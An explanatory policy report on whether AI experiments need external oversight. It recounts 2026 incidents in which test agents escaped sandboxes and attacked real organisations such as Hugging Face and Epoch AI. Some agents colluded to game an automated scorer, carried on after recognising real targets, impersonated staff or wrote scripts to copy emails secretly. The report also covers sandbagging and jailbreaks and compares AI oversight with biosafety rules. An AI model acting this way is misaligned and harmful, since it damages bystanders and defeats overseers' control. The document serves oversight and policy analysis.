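# Should AI labs be required to run dangerous capability and agent experiments under external oversight?

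## Which experiments are at issue and who runs them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, often before release, and a few outside bodies do the same. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as mount a cyberattack or help with a weapon. Much of this work now involves agents, which are AI models that are given a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and take many steps without a person approving each one. An agent experiment is any test or training run in which a model acts this way.

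Every experiment runs in a test environment, which consists of the computers, network and tasks that the experimenters set up for it. A sandbox is a test environment meant to be sealed off. Containment means the measures that keep an experiment's effects inside its environment. In 2026, several agent experiments had effects outside their test environments, on real systems and on people who had no part in the work. This raised the question of whether the law should govern the experiments themselves.

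### Four kinds of experiment

A test of hazardous knowledge can be as simple as an exam. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark includes questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that come close to what a malicious actor might want to know. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists it among the benchmarks that developers commonly use. The evaluator puts the questions to the model and scores the answers by machine. A second model can grade open-ended answers against rubrics written by subject experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described this method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The model under test has no tools, so any hazard lies in the text it produces. Stronger evidence requires more elaborate tests. In a threat simulation, novices work through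 a mock version of the steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

Experiments in which an agent attacks a simulated network differ because the model takes actions. AISI runs them on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks that mimic real ones. The agent works alone over many steps on a challenge, typically to find a protected piece of data. Scoring is easy, since the agent either finds the data or doesn't. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new range and an existing one to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

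Training runs can also be agent experiments. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the tasks need tools, the model in training is an agent. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, wrote in 2026 that it had counted RL runs on its most advanced models among its highest-risk work. It kept a significant number of workloads paused, including training and evaluation of its Astra models, until staff had moved them to environments that met a stricter security standard. Its competitor Anthropic also paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

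A statute that covered only "evaluations" would miss training runs, because developers don't start them to learn whether a model is dangerous. Training also changes the model, which a test ordinarily doesn't do. If the scoring rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it is still working to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, much as medical researchers breed mice with the disease they hope to treat. According to the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic deliberately made a reward-seeking version of Claude, its main model. A reward-seeking model pursues the score instead of the task behind it. Such training can fail. On Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers describe showing a model examples of cheating on software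 tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. The danger a model poses depends heavily on what its makers connect it to, so whether it was trained to misbehave is a poor guide to risk. A model that cheats on coding exercises in an isolated environment is less worrying than an ordinary model with cyber tools and an open network.

### Why testers remove safeguards and allow internet access

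A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which makes its capabilities hard to measure. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, declined to answer, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Evaluators therefore often use a safeguards-off model, a version without the released product's refusals, filters or classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers). AISI argued in 2024 that outside evaluators need a "Helpful Only" version, one not trained to refuse, to find a model's full capabilities.

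The case for testing models with their restrictions removed is strong, because refusals are not a dependable barrier. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that every model AISI had tested up to then was vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. Anyone deciding how well to protect a model needs to know what it could do once those restrictions fail. But the unrestricted version is itself dangerous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a real cyberattack.

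"Safeguards-off" also describes more than one configuration. In AISI's July test, the developers' cyber classifiers were off, but AISI had seen no clear need to forbid particular actions in models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. A helpful-only model has less of the restraint that this training provides. A legal definition written for one configuration could easily leave out the other.

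*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's abilities and never an upper one, which is a reason to test under permissive conditions. In its best example, now an old one, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The problem persists with newer models. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed the capability it measured. When an evaluator reports that a model failed, others can therefore always object that it was given too little support or computing power.

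AISI allowed internet access in July on the same reasoning, since a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

Removing safeguards and opening the network are more dangerous together, because the first removes a check on harmful actions and the second lets those actions reach people outside the experiment. Network access is not always deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment, which gave models a connection by mistake, and AISI's range, where the connection was intentional. Some questions can be studied in simulation instead. In September 2026,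 AISI used simulations to study how often GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain. It is unsettled how far simulations can replace experiments with network access, and much of the argument over containment depends on the answer.

### Who runs the experiments and who sees the results

Developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have internal teams for this work. They also hire contractors such as Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) bring their own tasks and scoring criteria. Among government institutes, AISI has run evaluations since November 2023 and assessed 30 models in its first two years, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Most of this information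 comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI. They class both Irregular and METR as third-party evaluators, and the distinction between contractors and independent examiners is not sharp.

A duty on "AI labs" alone would not cover everyone involved in these experiments. In the incidents Anthropic recounted in August 2026, the models were Anthropic's, but the test environments belonged to an outside evaluator and a government institute. Whoever drafts a rule has to decide whether it binds the owner of the model, the operator of the environment, or both.

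By default, the developer sees the results and decides who else does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors test (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). Some assessors design evaluations purely for the developer's internal use, and the Forum expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues found that outside assessors commonly get limited access to the model, limited information about it, and days rather than weeks to work.

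A government institute shares its results more widely, though mostly within official circles. AISI uses its findings in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It used to tell the public very little. In early 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation, and Raconteur later reported that AISI had tested 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations. AISI has since published much more, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and separate write-ups on named models.

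Those publications mostly concern what a model can do. Records of what happened during testing are separate, and they matter more to the people an experiment might affect. AISI chose to publish an account of its July incident, and it notified GitHub, the software platform involved, beforehand. A rule that required only capability results would not necessarily have led to either disclosure.

### What a law could require

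The debate concerns three requirements. Disclosure means telling someone outside the organisation, whether a regulator, an affected party or the public, that an experiment took place, what it found or what went wrong. External review means having the experiment examined by people who do not answer to the organisation running it. Containment standards specify the precautions a test environment must have, such as monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during the experiment.

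Containment, disclosure and external review can each exist without the others. A lab could meet a demanding containment standard and tell nobody, or publish everything about an experiment that it ran on an open network. Miles Brundage and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publication alone cannot show outsiders whether a developer's claims are true, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. This is a form of external review, but the auditors would mainly examine the developer's systems and practices rather than individual experiments.

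Any of the three could be more or less binding. The weakest form is a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish policies on the risks of their most advanced models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. The policies that METR first studied all relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra precautions. These thresholds set out what a lab should do once a test has found a dangerous capability, but they do much less to govern the test itself.

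Notification is stronger because the organisation must declare an experiment, though it may start without anyone's consent. Under prior approval, it may not start until a reviewer has agreed. Compulsion is a separate question from approval, though people often confuse the two. Parliament or Congress could impose a containment standard on every agent experiment, with penalties, without requiring anyone to approve individual runs. A lab could also voluntarily promise to wait for an outsider's consent.

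These experiments are themselves a safety measure, which is the central difficulty. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, a developer may release a model whose abilities nobody has measured. Even a company that tests a lot can test too little. Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It responded with more testing, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, to see what the model does when the only ways forward are forbidden. It would be perverse for a rule written in response to the incidents to make running that test harder than releasing the model. But the same test could hurt a bystander if it is carelessly contained. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open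 internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

Short testing periods make the problem worse. AISI estimated in 2024 that a standard round of tests takes one to two weeks and the most thorough kind takes several. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A ten-day approval procedure would have used up all of that time before testing began. Reviewers could instead approve the design in advance, since AISI already tries to write, review and sign off its experiments before it receives the model. But a reviewer who approves a design in the spring has to guess what the model tested that summer will be like, and AISI's own lapse involved a guess of this kind.

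## The test incidents of 2026

AISI's July test was one of several in 2026 that affected outsiders, and the causes differed. OpenAI meant to seal its test environment, but agents got out. Irregular, the security contractor, mistakenly left environments connected to the internet while testing models from several labs. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. A rule that would have prevented one of these incidents might not have prevented the others.

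### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. With some safeguards off, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these runs broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI described the damage in a technical report in August. Agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Agents also misused an account at a second company and an application that a customer of the hosting platform Modal was running there. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers'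 data.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw signs of disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, made repairs and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

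Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. The two companies compared findings on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

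Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

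METR and Redwood took no payment, but their remit was narrow. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation and OpenAI's repair plans. They also did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI's statements.

The obvious rule for test environments that are supposed to be sealed is to require isolation strong enough to contain the model being tested. A duty to stop testing after an alert might have helped more in this case, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. But that duty would have achieved little without a condition for restarting, because OpenAI did pause its cyber evaluations in early July and resumed them too soon.

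### One contractor and several labs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April.

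All six runs were capability tests in, or in contact with, an environment that belonged to Irregular, and the intended target was a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection until the July review.

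Anthropic considered the first incident the most serious. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

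The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Three incidents are also too few to justify a lighter rule for newer models.

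Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google, like Anthropic, had disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Bloomberg gave no dates or victims for the Meta and Google cases, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He told Bloomberg's audience in London that his company had not set up the isolation for those tests as intended, and that the fix had been simple.

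If incidents at four labs share a contractor's error, they are much weaker evidence about how carefully each lab works than four independent failures would be, but stronger evidence that a single supplier can expose much of the industry at once.

Anthropic believed that the environment was isolated, but nobody had checked properly, so a stricter standard of isolation would not have solved this problem by itself. Anthropic says that testing every possible internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the fault sooner. A rule aimed at this cause would require the environment's operator to verify the isolation before a run starts. It could also require a contractor that discovers a fault to warn all its clients, since their tests may have the same fault.

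### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's test design included an open connection, so no isolation failed. The ten runs that went wrong produced 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent invented identities to try to plant malware.

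The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within roughly an hour, but the agents had already been active for about three days.

A second case of this type came to light in the autumn. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would misbehave when given an impossible task. It asked agents, which it said ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to fetch the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The test was not a cyber evaluation, and according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the protections built into Google's interface for developers were on.

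On 20 October about 40 of these agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the maths benchmark. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours Epoch had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy on its site. Trajectory Labs found out when it reread the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning.

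The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents got past the restrictions and reached the real site again. From 26 October Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents sent its site another 65,000 requests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that the agents accessed no private data in any of the three events. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has admitted it should have asked permission before the first event.

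If the access is deliberate, a rule has to specify what the agents may touch and who must consent. Consent worked fairly well between Trajectory Labs and Epoch once they had spoken, because there was one obvious target. AISI could not have asked permission from everyone its agents might find on the internet, so an experiment like that would have to rely mainly on limits on where agents may go and monitoring that can interrupt them. A statute that covered only cyber evaluations, or only models with their safeguards turned off, would not have applied to the Epoch case.

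### Cases that came out later

More cases emerged between August and November, many with much less detail. On the day AISI reported its incident, OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests, one of which ended in a break-in at a real website. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six more safety incidents in mid-September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

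Outsiders found some of the activity. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, which it believed to be OpenAI's, had been using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found other sites. Transluce, an independent evaluator, then reported that agents had tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive in May and June. On 1 October, at least three months after the attempts, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* that Canada saw no sign of a breach and that OpenAI was reviewing the claim.

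OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The article omits the date and the harm, which would both matter a great deal if the site held personal records.

The largest count of incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. His office claims that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The alleged incidents include access to government databases that hold sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* also includes OpenAI's reply that it has investigated openly, notified the affected organisations, and faces a problem that every major lab has identified.

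Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

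### How long detection and disclosure took

Four of the incidents have dates precise enough to compare. Times in the table run from the start of the harmful activity. For Anthropic, they run from the earliest incident, which the company dates only to April. The table uses April 30, so Anthropic's figures are minimums.

| Incident | Activity began | Tester detected it | Tester told those affected | Tester told the public | Days from start to detection, notice and publication |
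|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8, 9 and 10 |
| Anthropic and Irregular | April | 23 July | 27 July | 30 July | At least 84, 88 and 91 |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 3, at most 10, and 10 |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | 20 October | By 21 October | 21 October | After 26 October | At most 1, 1, and more than 6 |

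The time between an incident and its disclosure varied mostly because some problems took longer to detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each went public within about a week of finding a problem, but Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay, and it might even reward a lab for not looking. Only a duty to monitor, or to review old transcripts at fixed intervals, would have shortened it.

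The OpenAI row also depends on the starting point. Detection took 11 days if counted from 8 July, the date of the first internet access in that round of tests. If the alert of 27 June counts as detection, OpenAI knew of the danger before the breach began and took more than three weeks to tell Hugging Face.

Victims could not always raise the alarm, because some did not know they had been breached. Hugging Face and Epoch, both technical organisations, spotted the intruders themselves. Anthropic's review covered three victims, one of them a security company, and the two that Anthropic reached learned of their breaches only because Anthropic told them. According to Inc. Russia, the California complaint alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, that some cases involved employees' personal data, and that most had never become public.

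### Sceptical readings

Some commentators see the incidents as little more than careless engineering. Lahav took this view of his own company's tests, and some security experts told Bloomberg that correctly configured guardrails might have prevented some of the breaches. A threat-hunting manager at the security vendor Forescout argued in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the OpenAI incident was not solely a failure of AI. Anthropic called its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

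This explanation is mostly convincing for the Irregular cases, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real and the connection should not have existed. It also explains part of what happened at OpenAI, where staff had set impossible tasks by accident and let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

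But bad engineering alone does not easily explain METR and Redwood's findings. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly took part. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made the agents less willing to attack. AISI's evidence is less clear. The institute could not determine whether its agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, and it asked readers to interpret the incident with caution.

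The order of events counts against the suspicion that these incidents were publicity, even though a story about an agent too capable for its sandbox in effect advertises the agent. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and outsiders found the German wiki. AISI has no product to sell, and if California is right that most of OpenAI's incidents stayed private, OpenAI passed up a great deal of publicity.

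However, labs have an interest in how these incidents are described. Anthropic's post dwells on the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is reassuring about the facts in the report, but less so about the questions the investigators had agreed not to examine.

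Some of the incidents caused no serious damage. AISI, Epoch and the Canadian archive reported no successful breach. In other cases, agents took credentials, private code and production data, which is real harm but well short of a disaster. The harm also includes time spent on recovery. California's complaint alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

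The damage also stayed limited for reasons that had little to do with the testers. A public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious code. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity there fell sharply once many runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful for tricking the scorer. At that point, OpenAI had not yet noticed the activity. Regulators should be wary of treating the small losses of 2026 as a measure of how well the labs' containment worked.

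### Why the cases give no rate for the industry

The difference between Anthropic's and AISI's incident rates is very little evidence of which organisation is safer, because the two counted different things. Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500) in which a model gained unauthorised access, across a large collection of tests, most of which were supposed to have no internet connection. AISI counted ten runs out of 122 (about one in 12) in which a model took any unsanctioned action, successful or not, on two challenges with the internet open.

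The number of known incidents also depends on which labs looked for them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its cases. That search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, though OpenAI's warnings in May and some of its earliest signs of internet access came from training runs. A lab that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may never have checked. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures show that the problem extends beyond two companies, but they still come from organisations that chose to report or were exposed by others.

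California's figure of 80 covers only one company, and even if a court accepts it, nobody can tell whether it is high or low without knowing the number of runs. To calculate a rate, a regulator would need a common definition of an incident and a count of experiments from every lab, including those that found nothing.

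## How biosafety oversight works and how well it has worked

Biosafety is the practice of keeping dangerous organisms inside laboratories. It is a precedent for overseeing AI experiments because its rule-makers also had to decide how to contain the work, who should review it, which accidents must be reported and whom the rules should bind. The United States has two main systems. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, apply to institutions that take its money. The Federal Select Agent Program is legally binding on anyone who holds certain pathogens or toxins.

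### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with this recombinant DNA until they understood the risks better. The pause was voluntary, and scientists generally kept to it.

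About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as restricted rooms and ventilated cabinets, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants considered a few experiments too dangerous for any containment then available. They had almost no data on the risks, so they ranked the experiments mostly by judgment. They largely set aside deliberate misuse. Concern about misuse much later led to separate reviews of whether some experiments should happen at all.

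NIH turned these principles into its Guidelines in June 1976. It made them a condition of its grants, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own research, but private companies could choose whether to comply. Congress considered bills to cover industry but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. As years passed without a known disaster from recombinant DNA, NIH loosened the rules in stages.

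The NIH Guidelines are still tied to funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they apply to all such research at an organisation that receives NIH support for any of it, including projects that NIH does not fund. A company without that support does not have to follow them. A similar rule would have little effect on the large AI developers, because they don't depend on research grants.

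### What each biosafety level adds

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a manual with NIH that describes four biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, no eating at the bench, safe disposal of waste |
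| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, training for the specific organism, ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, cabinets for all open handling of the organism |
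| 4 | Deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | An isolated zone with its own air system, sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out |

The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. Growing a microbe in large volumes or spraying it into the air can call for more protection than examining a small sample. The manual is guidance, so a laboratory has to follow it only when a funder, a regulator or its own institution requires it.

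### One experiment from proposal to incident report

In February 2026, the biosafety committee of a San Diego research institute considered a plan to study skin inflammation in rodents. The researchers would use dust mite extract and a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria to give the animals a condition like human eczema.

A review of this kind starts with a risk assessment. For a microbe, the researcher looks up its risk group, which ranks its danger to people from 1 to 4, and considers what the experiment will do with it. The researcher then proposes a biosafety level, and the committee makes its own assessment. According to SDBRI's *IBC Minutes* (2026), the committee rated the San Diego plan as low risk, confirmed the staff's training, and assigned biosafety level 2 and its equivalent for animal work. Members also raised small points of the kind that a reviewer who knows the building can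 catch. They asked about the safety cabinet in the animal room and added inhalation to the listed risks.

An institutional biosafety committee needs at least five members, and at least two must have no other tie to the institution. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that the most sensitive categories of experiment need approval from both NIH and the committee before work begins. Other experiments need only the committee's approval, some need only notification, and many low-risk ones are exempt. NIH therefore reviews few experiments in advance.

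After approving a project, the committee must check periodically that researchers are following the rules. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives institutions 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. They must immediately report any spill or accident that clearly exposes someone at biosafety level 2, or that may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4.

None of these duties to NIH applied to the San Diego plan, because it involved no recombinant DNA, but the committee reviewed it anyway. NIH wrote its rules in 1976 around the technique that worried people at the time, so the rules can cover a harmless modified microbe and miss a dangerous natural one.

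### The Select Agent Program

Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. Under a law passed the next year, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register, whether or not they take federal money. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and toxins such as ricin. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the registration programme.

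An applicant to the Federal Select Agent Program names the biological agents, the rooms, the work and every person who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years, and may return unannounced. The FBI checks each person's records. The programme reports that 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had access at the end of 2024. It carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people. A few types of experiment need separate prior approval, such as giving a listed pathogen resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

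Registration can be slow. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, two dated from 2019. The programme approved one of them that year, and the other applicant gave up. But a registered laboratory can run many experiments under one certificate and request amendments as its work changes. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024. For AI tests that have to fit into a week or two, registering the operator and its test environment would be far more practical than approving each run.

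A registered laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. For a theft or loss, it must also file a written form within seven days, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, refer an organisation for fines, and alert the FBI to possible crimes. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one organisation for investigation. The programme cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be right, but lenient inspections could also explain the small number.

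Regulators have imposed substantial penalties in the past, but in at least one case they did so only after an outsider uncovered the problem. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning laboratory equipment, and the university did not report the infection. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered it the following year through a records request. CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid $1 million.

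### The accident record

The programme's latest annual report lists 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts in 2024. A release is any occupational exposure or any escape past the first barrier, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 caused illness or spread beyond a laboratory. The organisation recovered the agent in one of the nine losses, and the other eight were record-keeping problems.

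Laboratories outside the programme reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. These are often hospital or diagnostic laboratories that receive a patient's sample without knowing what is in it, so most of the known exposures happened where staff had no reason to take special precautions. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that obtained several of the programme's earlier reports, describes a similar pattern in one of them, in which 138 of 193 releases involved handling an agent outside a cabinet or other protective equipment.

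The programme also reports that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory since 2003. This is a good record, but it excludes work the programme doesn't regulate. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after infection with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium. His death isn't counted because the programme had exempted that strain, which it considered too mild to regulate.

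*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) compiles cases from journals, media reports and accident databases. It lists 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Routine work with familiar microbes made many more people ill than work with exotic ones. Nearly half of all the infections came from a single type of *Salmonella*, mostly in an outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states.

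The total depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, counts 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. That is more than double the earlier count, and three more years of accidents are unlikely to explain the difference.

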